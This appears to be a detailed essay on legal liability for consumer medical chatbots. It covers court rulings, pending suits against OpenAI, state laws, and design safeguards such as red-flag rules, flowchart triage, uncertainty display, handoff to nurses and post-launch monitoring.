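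Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

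Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions would now fail in California as well. AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still raise other defences, including that the user was at fault.

Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) when they conclude that disclosure gives a company only limited protection from liability. The ruling supports this only indirectly, because it mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) calls the ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially.

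Moffatt had a stronger reason than a medical chatbot's user to trust the advice, but also an easier way to check it. An airline sets its own fares, so its customers have good reason to believe what it tells them about fares. A chatbot company has no such authority over whether a pain is a blood clot. But Moffatt could have found the right answer with one click, and the tribunal still didn't expect that check, while a person with chest pain at two in the morning has no check that easy.

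Disclaimers weighed heavily in OpenAI's favour in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and the summary falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group. Walters sued for defamation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that under Georgia law a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. The judge found that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's summary that way. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that she wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccurate information.

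Riehl had much more than a footer to warn him that the answer might be wrong. AEI, a think tank, reports that ChatGPT told him it couldn't open the link he had provided and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that he knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

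In a medical case, the person suing would instead be the reader, who did believe the answer and was injured as a result. The chatbot would probably have given only a general warning. A warning such as "I can't tell from this whether your heart is involved, so don't rely on me tonight" would be closer to what Riehl saw, and a court would have good reason to give it more weight than "AI can make mistakes".

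A user's agreement to the terms of service may protect companies less than they hope. In an earlier filing in the Walters case, OpenAI argued that Riehl had accepted terms requiring him to "verify" ChatGPT's output and take responsibility for it. The court ruled for OpenAI on three other grounds: the statement wasn't defamatory, OpenAI hadn't been careless or malicious, and Walters could recover no damages.

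The ruling on negligence may be more useful to companies than the one on disclaimers. The judge held that OpenAI wasn't negligent just because it knew that ChatGPT could make mistakes, since that would make it liable for every error no matter how careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. An injured patient could point to the added instruction that helped a model catch more emergencies in Yamin and colleagues' tests. A jury could find a company negligent for never trying such an easy change, even if its chatbot displayed a disclaimer.

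### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took all possible care. This would be a much bigger threat to chatbot companies than a claim about careless statements, but it applies only if a court accepts that the chatbot, or the part that caused the harm, is a product.

The main authority against strict liability for published advice is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the publisher and lost. The court reasoned that product liability law deals with tangible things such as tyres and insecticides, and that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from writing and publishing.

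The Ninth Circuit accepted that some information is a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. The Ninth Circuit suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be another example, but it considered a book about how to use a compass "pure thought and expression".

A medical chatbot has features of both a book and an instrument. Its answer to "What is angina?" is much like a page of a book. But when a 58-year-old man enters his age, medicines and symptoms and asks whether to call an ambulance, the answer is more like an instrument reading. It applies only to his case, and he intends to act on it within minutes.

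The court also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book, but its reasons apply poorly to chatbot companies. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the text and had only bought copies from a British publisher, whereas OpenAI trains its models, writes their instructions, tests their medical answers and publishes the results. The court noted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, citing as an example a California case in which the magazine *Good Housekeeping* had examined a product and given it a seal of approval. A company does something similar when it announces that physicians preferred its chatbot's answers to those of other physicians.

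The mushroom hunters also asked the court to require a warning that readers couldn't fully rely on the book. The judges refused because a publisher would have to investigate the contents to know what to warn about, and they had just ruled that publishers have no duty to investigate. The argument implies that a useful warning requires knowing where the errors are. Chatbot companies can find out where their chatbots make errors, but the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" gives users none of that information.

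The most important ruling on the other side is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Judges assume at this stage that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not decide who was at fault. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

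Lawyers for injured users therefore have a reason to attack the chatbot's design rather than its words. Objecting that the app told a user to stay at home sounds like a complaint about speech, so a lawyer could instead argue that the company built an app that gives advice on chest pain without first asking whether the pain is spreading.

### Why a warning doesn't excuse an unsafe design

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's later summary of product law, divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked ladder rung. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks and omitting them makes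 the product not reasonably safe.

A good enough disclaimer is a defense to the claim that the company failed to warn, but not to the claim about design. Under the official comments to section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place, because users may be inattentive or may not be motivated to follow a warning. The experiments on chatbot warnings raise the same doubts. The older Restatement was more favorable to sellers, since one of its comments let them assume that people would read and heed a warning.

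An outline of tort law from NYU Law gives the classic test, *B* < *PL*, under which a safer design is worth requiring if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. Suppose a chatbot that asked about red flags before giving advice would miss 5% of emergencies instead of 10%, and that one health conversation in 1,000 concerns an emergency. In a million conversations, it would catch 50 more emergencies. If 70% of users followed the advice, 35 more people would reach care. If we assume, for illustration, that each delayed emergency causes a loss of $100,000, the change would be worth $3.5 million, or $3.50 a conversation.

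The burden includes the new design's own errors. If it wrongly told one more user in 200 to go to hospital, 5,000 people in a million would get that advice and 3,500 would follow it. At $1,000 a visit, that would cancel the whole benefit. A company could therefore defend a design that misses some emergencies, but it would need good test data to do so, and a disclaimer would add very little to its defense.

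California, where Scott Winters and the parents of Bowen Wan have sued, has its own version of the test. A user can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the company fails to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. A disclaimer probably helps the company more under the consumer-expectations test, because it lowers what people expect. But judges sometimes reserve that test for products ordinary people understand well, and few people understand language models.

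Drug companies can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. Consumer medical chatbots have no doctor between the company and the user, so the warning has to work on a layperson who may be ill and frightened.

### Asking users to give up the right to sue

A waiver, unlike a disclaimer, is a promise not to sue. Companies often put both in the same terms of service. Courts are more suspicious of waivers, especially in health care.

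The leading case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). The university's hospital admitted Hugo Tunkl only after he signed a form releasing it from liability for negligence. He sued over his treatment, and the California Supreme Court held the release invalid because it affected the public interest. The court listed features that make such a release invalid, and said a transaction needn't have all of them. The table compares the hospital with a consumer medical chatbot, and the entries for the chatbot are judgements that no court has made.

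| Feature | Hospital | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public generally thinks the business suitable for regulation | Yes | Partly |
| The service is important and often a practical necessity | Yes | Disputed |
| It is open to any member of the public | Yes | Yes |
| The seller has much more bargaining power | Yes | Yes |
| The terms are standard, with no option to pay for protection against negligence | Yes | Yes |
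| The customer is under the seller's control | Yes | No |

The stronger a company's case that people with little access to care need chatbots, the more a chatbot resembles a service that people can't do without, and the weaker the company's liability waiver becomes. A company that wants its waiver to hold would do better to argue that users have plenty of other places to get advice.

Even a valid waiver binds only the people who agreed to it, so it might not stop a claim by a child whose parent asked the chatbot for advice.

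### The suits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (ARY News, 2026), a Reuters report, describes his allegations. He had been having dizzy spells, and says that GPT-4o told him to limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly said this probably wasn't dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it.

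Winters also says that ChatGPT at first advised him to consult a medical professional but eventually stopped. OpenAI can argue that he had already been warned, while Winters can argue that the warnings stopped as the advice became more personal, when he needed them most. ChatGPT's footer presumably stayed on the screen, so the case may test whether a fixed disclaimer still counts as a warning after the chatbot stops giving its own.

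OpenAI's reply relies on the same idea as the disclaimer. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that ChatGPT isn't a doctor, that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies a much bigger challenge. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and of putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. He wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help, and to pause the rollout of its health product until outside auditors have checked its safety. OpenAI opened that product to US users the same month.

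CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, from October 2026, reports a later suit in which David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, accuses OpenAI of breaking California law. He says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began using it. His reliance may be harder to defend than Winters's, because a doctor had given him a competing opinion. In this he resembles Grace Morales, who had her own reasons to doubt the parole officer.

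On 27 October the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died earlier in the year, sued OpenAI in California. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) adds that she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero, and that the suit includes product-liability claims. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that Altman is also a defendant. In an earlier suit, filed in May, the parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances. OpenAI called that case heartbreaking and said it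 was continuously working to improve ChatGPT's safety.

These suits are only months old, and no court has tested the allegations. Plaintiffs will also have to show that the advice changed what happened. The harm model used earlier gives a rough idea of how hard that is. If 100 people with an emergency are wrongly reassured, 70% follow the chatbot's advice, and 70% would have sought care on their own, then 79 stay at home. Of those, 49 (62%) would have sought care without the reassurance. Civil courts require plaintiffs to show that something is more likely than not, so the average plaintiff would meet the standard. If only half would have sought care on their own, the figure falls to 41% and the average plaintiff would not meet it.

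Judges and juries decide on the evidence about one person, not on averages, and chatbot logs are unusually good evidence. A log showing that someone wrote "I'm about to drive to the hospital, should I?" would strongly support a claim that the reply affected their decision, while one in which the user kept looking for reasons not to go would help the company.

### State laws on posing as a clinician

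California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bans AI companies from using terms, letters or phrases, in advertising or in the system itself, that suggest a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can enforce the ban.

A sentence such as "I'm an AI, not a doctor" makes it easier to comply with AB 489. The law covers who the chatbot appears to be but not the quality of its advice, so a chatbot could comply in every reply and still tell a man having a heart attack to take an antacid.

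An older California law, AB 3030, requires a disclaimer when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their care. The message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law doesn't cover a consumer chatbot with no clinic behind it, and that chatbot's advice to "consult a professional" may not help someone who has no doctor.

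Other states have gone further on mental health. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work. Nevada bars AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental or behavioural health care. A disclaimer wouldn't make an AI therapy product legal in Illinois, because the ban applies to what the software does.

### Fine print and consumer protection

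The test under consumer protection law is whether a company's overall message misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal law, has long held that fine print can explain a claim but not contradict it. In its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC warned that written disclosures and fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression.

Courts have taken a similar view. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered fruit snacks whose packaging showed fruits that weren't in them. The ingredients list on the side was accurate, but the court held that shoppers don't have to read it to correct a misleading picture on the front. Much earlier, in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, a New Jersey court refused to let a car maker limit its warranty in small print. According to Justia's *Advanced Torts Cases Outline*, the rule from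 that case is that a maker must make the consumer aware of such a disclaimer or make it clear and explicit.

A chatbot's marketing is like the front of a package. If a company tells the public that its product recommends emergency care in 99% of the cases that need it, that is still a promise even if the fine print says the product isn't for diagnosis, and the company would need evidence for the number. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries of patient records to hospitals, over similar claims about how rarely its software produced made-up information. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures.

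Regulators can enforce consumer protection law before anyone is hurt. Users have a harder time suing. Under California's unfair competition law, a person who sues must have lost money or property, and most users of a free chatbot haven't paid anything.

### Whether a clear warning makes reliance unreasonable

Companies can argue that the user could read that the chatbot makes mistakes and isn't a doctor, chose to follow its advice anyway, and should bear the result. The chatbot is also useful to people who don't rely on its advice, such as patients preparing questions for an appointment, so the warning isn't a sham. If courts gave the warning no weight, companies would gain less from being honest about errors. AEI argues that the *Walters* ruling encourages companies to disclose their products' problems.

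Lawyers for users can reply, with good reason, that the company invited people to rely on the advice and should not then call them unreasonable for doing so. The company built a system that asks about symptoms, remembers earlier answers, may read medical records, and tells a particular person what to do. Its own announcements compare the chatbot's answers favourably with doctors'. Such statements can make a chatbot a medical device by showing its intended use, and they also show that the company expected reliance.

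*First Amendment Imperialism and the Constitutionalization of Tort Liability*, a law review article, gives the example of a ladder owner who tells someone the ladder is safe when he should know that a rung is weak. If the person falls, the owner is liable for negligence, even though all he did was speak. Few people would think that adding "but I could be wrong" excused him, because he had better information than the listener and didn't share it. A chatbot company is in roughly the same position if it knows its product tends to miss emergencies that develop slowly and displays only "AI can make mistakes".

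Both sides can probably be right, but about different chatbot answers. The next table gives a judgement of how much a general warning should help the company with each of four kinds of advice.

| Advice | Can the user check it in time? | Weight of a general warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a word on a lab report means | Yes, with a quick search | High |
| Whether a mole needs a doctor this month | Yes, by booking an appointment | Moderate |
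| How to taper a daily medicine | Yes, by calling a pharmacist | Moderate, and lower for a detailed schedule |
| Whether chest pain can wait until morning | Hardly | Low |

In the last row, a disclaimer would have to do the most to protect users, and the company has the weakest grounds for saying that they should have known better. The company could still win, though, because a jury may question why a user who had already decided to call an ambulance let one reassuring sentence outweigh everything else and stayed home.

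Evidence about warnings could also matter in court. *Garcia v. Superior Court* ties the duty of care to whether the speaker should expect people to rely on the statement. If a company's own tests show that most users follow the advice despite the warning, a plaintiff could demand those tests and use them to prove that the company expected reliance. Like the FDA's intent test, this gives companies a reason not to run the tests. But a company that skipped them would have no evidence that its warning works, and would have to explain to a jury why it never checked its main safety feature.

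A jury usually decides whether someone's reliance was reasonable, unless the facts allow only one answer. A disclaimer will therefore seldom end a medical case early the way the warnings did in *Walters*. An early ruling in the Winters or Wan case is more likely to concern whether ChatGPT is a product.

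## What to add beyond a disclaimer

Unlike a disclaimer, many other safeguards change the chatbot's advice. In the harm model used earlier, the better chatbot under-triages 10% of emergencies, and adding a general disclaimer led to 140 fewer people reaching care per 10,000 emergencies. If the company instead added a check that caught half of the missed emergencies, 500 people would get correct advice in place of false reassurance, and if 70% followed it, 350 more people would reach care. For the weak chatbot, which misses half of all emergencies, the same check would bring 1,750 more people to care, compared with 140 more for the disclaimer.

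Most of the evidence on particular safeguards comes from simulated patients, so the real gains are uncertain.

### Limits on scope

A company can have its chatbot refuse certain requests. The chatbot might explain what a medicine is for but decline to write a schedule for stopping it, and give the user a pharmacist's number instead. Schedules for stopping epilepsy medicine are a good candidate for refusal, because a wrong one can be fatal and the user usually has time to ask a professional.

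An incomplete list of permitted topics is safer than an incomplete list of forbidden ones, which leaves open any danger that nobody thought to list. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a permitted list. It follows 100 published flowcharts and tells the user to seek medical attention if a complaint matches none of them.

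These limits reduce access. Someone without a doctor gets little from being told to see one, and may instead ask another chatbot that has no limits. The limits also have to cover the whole product, because most health conversations in ChatGPT took place outside its health area.

### Fixed rules for red flags

A chatbot can use fixed rules instead of the LLM to make decisions about emergencies. The LLM may still pick out the facts from a message, but a written rule determines the advice, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain with sweating. The same facts always give the same advice, and a doctor can read the rules and correct them.

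*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks mental-health chatbots' replies against four rules, which two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on. One rule requires any reply to a person in crisis to include a crisis line, and another forbids a reply from naming a medicine and giving a dose for it. An LLM, Llama-3.3-70B, answers 15 questions about the exchange, a text search looks for the numbers 988 and 911, and software applies the rules to the results.

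The researchers also had the same LLM read the rules and apply them by itself. It marked 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis line as needing one. When the researchers asked it only whether those 55 contained a crisis line, it found one in 54. In this test at least, the LLM was much better at spotting a fact than at applying a rule to it.

However, the rule system's false-alarm rate for crises was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for the judge. This is likely in part because the system assumes the more dangerous answer whenever the LLM can't determine a fact. After a revision, the system also blocked replies to 16.0% of borderline health questions, up from 6.0%, although most of a panel of safety models had judged those questions harmless. Only about six of the 50 extra blocks came from changes to the rules. The rest came from rewording the questions that the LLM answers, so even an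 unchanged rule needs retesting whenever those questions change.

A rule applied to one message at a time can miss a danger that emerges over several. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reads the whole conversation. A small model flags possible risk of harm to the user or others, and a second model checks each flag to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events. If the second model confirms the risk, the system adds a clinical protocol to the chatbot's instructions for its next reply. Five licensed psychologists judged the resulting conversations without knowing that there were two versions.

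With the system on, the estimated chance of a proper escalation rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. The system flagged 92% of risky conversations and did not flag 85% of safe ones. Its main weakness was timing, because a late alarm doesn't help someone who has already read a reassuring answer and closed the app. Among 264 risky conversations, it first flagged the risk at the same message as the psychologists in 55%, one message late in 14%, at least two messages late in 21%, and never in about 8%.

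Nine of the ten researchers work for Sword Health, which built the system, and an LLM played the patients. Physical red flags such as sweating with chest pain are more concrete than hints of suicidal intent, so rules for them may work better, but neither study tested that.

Fixed rules could also stop a chatbot from taking back a warning, which happened with the health chatbots tested in South Africa, Kenya and India. Once a rule applies, the instruction it triggers could stay on the screen until the user reports something specific, such as having seen a clinician. A remark that the problem is probably nothing wouldn't remove the instruction.

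### Asking for missing information

No rule can act on a symptom the user hasn't mentioned. Hua and colleagues built CARE-Bench to test whether LLMs notice when information is missing. Its 500 cases come from medical dialogues, online consultations and clinicians' follow-up questions, and each reveals the patient's story in up to three stages. Each stage has one right action: ask for more information, advise self-care, advise a non-urgent appointment, or advise urgent care. The researchers ran 11 models on 269 stages and used GPT-5.5, one of the 11, to classify the replies. On a sample of replies, two human reviewers agreed with its classifications 95% and 85% of the time.

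When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent appointment before they knew enough to choose. With the instruction, 73.9% of replies were correct at the last stage of each case, when all the facts were available, compared with 58.4% over all stages. Part of that gap comes from the different mix of right answers at the last stage.

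The same short instruction had opposite effects on different models, as the next table shows.

| Model | Instruction | Missed urgent cases | False urgent advice | Unneeded referrals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 15.7% | 18.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 9.8% | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 15.7% | 14.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 23.5% | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | No | 45.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
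| Gemini Pro | Yes | 37.3% | 6.0% | 14.6% |

Across only 51 urgent stages, the instruction cut GPT-5.5's misses from eight to five but raised Claude Haiku's from eight to twelve. These changes are small, and newer models have since replaced some of those in the table. But a company can't assume that an instruction that made one model safer will do the same for another.

Chatbots that do ask questions still don't learn everything. In *ELICITED*, models interviewed simulated emergency patients for ten rounds of one question each. After two rounds, they had drawn out about 19% of the facts the patient could report. This rose to 53% after six rounds and 58% to 68% after ten, so the last four rounds added less than half as much as the four before them. In the benchmark's own sample dialogues, the facts most relevant to urgency tended to come out early, and 86% of them were known after ten rounds.

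This suggests that the chatbot should ask a few questions, starting with red flags, and stop once no answer could change its advice. A frightened person is unlikely to answer ten. The interviewing models in *ELICITED* also had access to vital signs such as heart rate, which most people at home can't supply.

The chatbot also has to use the patient's answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models performing triage hold on to the patient's first complaint and fail to take later information into account. If someone starts with dizziness and later mentions a weak arm, the chatbot may still treat the case as ordinary dizziness. The fixed rules are therefore worth running again after every answer.

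### One clear next step

When Hua and colleagues asked ChatGPT about dizziness, its reply mixed self-care advice, emergency warnings and questions. They judged that it should have asked its questions and added only brief advice on staying safe in the meantime, because the answers would have determined what to do next. Weakness on one side of the body would call for an ambulance, while a skipped meal followed by a quick recovery might need only self-care.

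A better reply might tell the user to sit down and not drive, then ask whether their face, arm or leg is weak or numb on one side and whether they have trouble speaking. It would leave everything else until the user answers.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar standard to emergencies. An answer gets the top mark for escalation only if its advice is prominent and unambiguous, names the right level of care, and contains no hedging that could affect the outcome. By that standard, "call an ambulance, though I may be wrong" is worse than "call an ambulance".

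If a reply gives only one instruction and that instruction is wrong, nothing else in the reply protects the user. Earlier, six models often told a simulated patient with diabetic ketoacidosis to get seen today, and added that some readings should send them to the emergency department. Cutting the reply to "get seen today" would have removed the emergency advice, which might have saved the patient. A short reply should therefore keep one line of safety-netting after the main instruction. CARE-Bench scored only the replies, so it can't show how much shorter ones would help a reader who is actually dizzy.

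### Flowcharts that guide the conversation

Liu and colleagues' system, TriageMD, combines several of these safeguards. It uses flowcharts from the American Medical Association's *Family Medical Guide*, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action such as seeing a doctor. One AI agent picks the flowchart that fits the person's age, sex and main complaint, a second decides whether each reply means yes, no or neither, and a third rewrites the next question in friendly language. The LLM handles the conversation while the flowchart determines the advice. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, divides the work similarly but has a clinician supervising.

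The published figures, 95.29% for finding the right flowchart and 99.10% for following it, both need careful reading. The first is the share of cases in which the right flowchart was among the top three results of a text search. The agent's single choice, which is what a patient would normally get, was right 84.66% of the time. It often chose wrongly when a message mentioned two related symptoms, and confusing a pair such as chest pain and shortness of breath is worrying.

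The 99.10% success rate treats only one outcome as a failure, which is when the system confidently misreads a reply and moves on. Wrongly reading a clear reply as uncertain and asking again still counts as a success. This is a sensible definition for safety, but the errors build up over a conversation. With a 0.9% chance of a confident mistake at each question, about 5% of six-question conversations would contain at least one. Given the 84.66% accuracy in choosing the flowchart, only about 80% of conversations would use the right flowchart and avoid every such mistake. Some errors would be harmless, because different branches can end in the same advice.

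LLMs wrote all the test messages, and the researchers checked whether the system followed the flowchart, not whether the final advice suited the patient. The flowcharts date from 2011. The system also cannot yet detect when it has chosen the wrong flowchart or taken a wrong branch.

The big advantage of a flowchart is that a clinician can see afterwards which answer led to which advice, and can change the flowchart if it is wrong. A clinic or company could use flowcharts for the few complaints where errors do the most harm, such as chest pain, breathing trouble and sudden neurological symptoms, and let the LLM answer freely about topics such as vitamins.

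### Marking uncertainty on particular claims

A general disclaimer casts the same doubt on every answer. Developers could instead mark the claims most likely to be wrong, so users know what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 US adults, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw doubtful words highlighted in red.

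None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. The word highlights made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for the group without them. People who saw scores for each reasoning step clicked a link to a source for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the participants treated the display as a check in itself.

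How these scores are produced probably explains some of this. The word highlights measured the model's certainty about its next word, not whether the claim was true. A model can be uncertain between two equally good words and then give a wrong dose with high certainty. The other scores were the model's own estimates, which tend to be overconfident. Showing a stronger warning only when the model's confidence score was low would have missed all 23 emergencies that Weilnhammer and colleagues found under-triaged in their psychiatric test.

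Plain wording may work better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A chatbot could also explain what information it lacks, for instance that nobody can rule out a heart attack without an ECG. That is true whatever the model's confidence, and the user learns where to get the missing information.

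### Sources people can check

Citing sources helps with questions that aren't urgent. Readers can check a claim about a vaccine in seconds if the link opens at the exact sentence supporting it, but a link to a hospital's home page is nearly useless.

Even when users check the AI's answers, they often miss its mistakes. When shown no uncertainty display, Villavicencio and colleagues' participants opened links for more than half the questions but still accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got only half the questions right. Nearly all the participants whose education was recorded had a degree, so users without one might do worse. When a link was broken, some participants concluded that the AI had made a mistake.

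Citing a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for doctors using the CORA system. The company therefore has to test whether each source supports the claim beside it.

### Friction before risky actions

Friction means an extra step that slows the user down, such as a question they must answer before the chatbot shows a medication schedule. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on how making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Browser warnings about malware, which most Chrome users heeded, work in a similar way. But holding back the AI's final answer didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance in Bo and colleagues' experiment.

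Friction makes most sense when it slows decisions to put off care but not decisions to seek it. If someone has mentioned a red flag and then writes that they are going to bed, the chatbot can ask them to confirm that they have no one-sided weakness, chest pain or trouble breathing. It should never add a similar step before the button that calls an ambulance. Because this design mainly affects decisions that could be dangerous, it could help even when the chatbot is usually right. In the harm model, the same was true of warnings that reduce reliance only on wrong advice.

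People will click through without reading if the chatbot asks for confirmation too often. Confirmations therefore have to be rare, which again depends on rules with few false alarms.

### Passing the user to a person

The last safeguard during a conversation is transfer to a nurse or an emergency line. The simplest version is a button that dials the right number. A fuller version connects the user to a nurse who can already see the conversation, so a frightened person doesn't have to explain everything again.

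*Relic and Gumi* (2026) describes a small pilot of an AI companion called Gumi, which is not a medical chatbot. If the software detected an emergency, it would message the researcher and a contact the participant had chosen. Nothing triggered an alert during the pilot, so the arrangement remains untested. The paper says a larger study would need to decide in advance what triggers an alert, what words the user sees, who is on duty, and how quickly they respond. It also warns against implying that somebody is watching all the time. A user who believes a nurse is monitoring the chat may wait for the nurse instead of calling an ambulance.

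Emergency numbers must match the user's country, since 911 doesn't work everywhere. The paper treats automatic calls to emergency services as out of scope unless the developer has justified them separately, had them reviewed, and obtained consent. A false alarm could send an ambulance or police to someone's home.

Staffing is the biggest expense of live transfer to nurses. If ChatGPT transferred one in a thousand of its 300 million weekly health users, nurses would take 300,000 calls a week. At ten minutes a call, with each nurse on calls for 30 hours a week, that would require about 1,700 nurses. If false alarms raised the share to 5%, it would require more than 80,000. Live transfer is much more realistic for a small health service than for a general chatbot, which will probably have to rely on buttons and existing nurse lines.

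Scott Winters, who is suing OpenAI over delayed care for a clot, wants ChatGPT to end the conversation when a user needs immediate help. That would stop the chatbot from talking someone out of seeking care, but the user could no longer ask it questions, such as whether to unlock the front door for the ambulance crew. It seems safer for the chatbot to keep the emergency instruction fixed on the screen and refuse to discuss alternatives than to end the chat.

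### Monitoring and withdrawal

After launch, the company needs to log the user's messages, the chatbot's replies, the version of the model and its instructions, the rules that fired, and the warnings shown on screen. Without these records, nobody can tell whether the model, a rule or a recent update caused the chatbot to miss an emergency. Users, relatives and clinicians should also have an easy way to report harm, because the log will not show what happens after the user closes the app. The FDA can require some monitoring after it authorises a device, but most consumer chatbots are not subject to such requirements.

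Clinicians should also read a sample of conversations, but a random sample would contain hardly any emergencies. Suppose a million conversations a month include 1,000 emergencies, and an automatic filter flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 51,000 conversations, including 900 emergencies. Clinicians would have to read about 17,000 of the flagged conversations to find 300 emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid $65 for 12 ratings, and at that rate the reading would cost about $92,000 a month. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a small company might need a better filter or less frequent reviews.

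The filter would miss the other 100 emergencies, which are too rare among the remaining 949,000 conversations for a modest random sample to find. The company can estimate how many emergencies the filter misses by running test cases through it each month.

The company needs to set a withdrawal threshold before launch, because once it sees bad results it will find reasons to delay. Suppose the highest acceptable miss rate is 1%, and the company agrees to withdraw the chatbot's urgency advice if clinicians find eight or more misses among 300 emergencies in a month. The next table gives the chance that this rule triggers in a given month.

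| True miss rate | Chance of triggering withdrawal |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | about 1% |
| 2% | about 25% |
| 3% | about 68% |
| 5% | about 98% |

The rule rarely penalizes a chatbot that meets the limit and nearly always detects a serious failure within a month. It takes longer to detect a chatbot that misses 2%, so the company could add a second rule for the total over several months.

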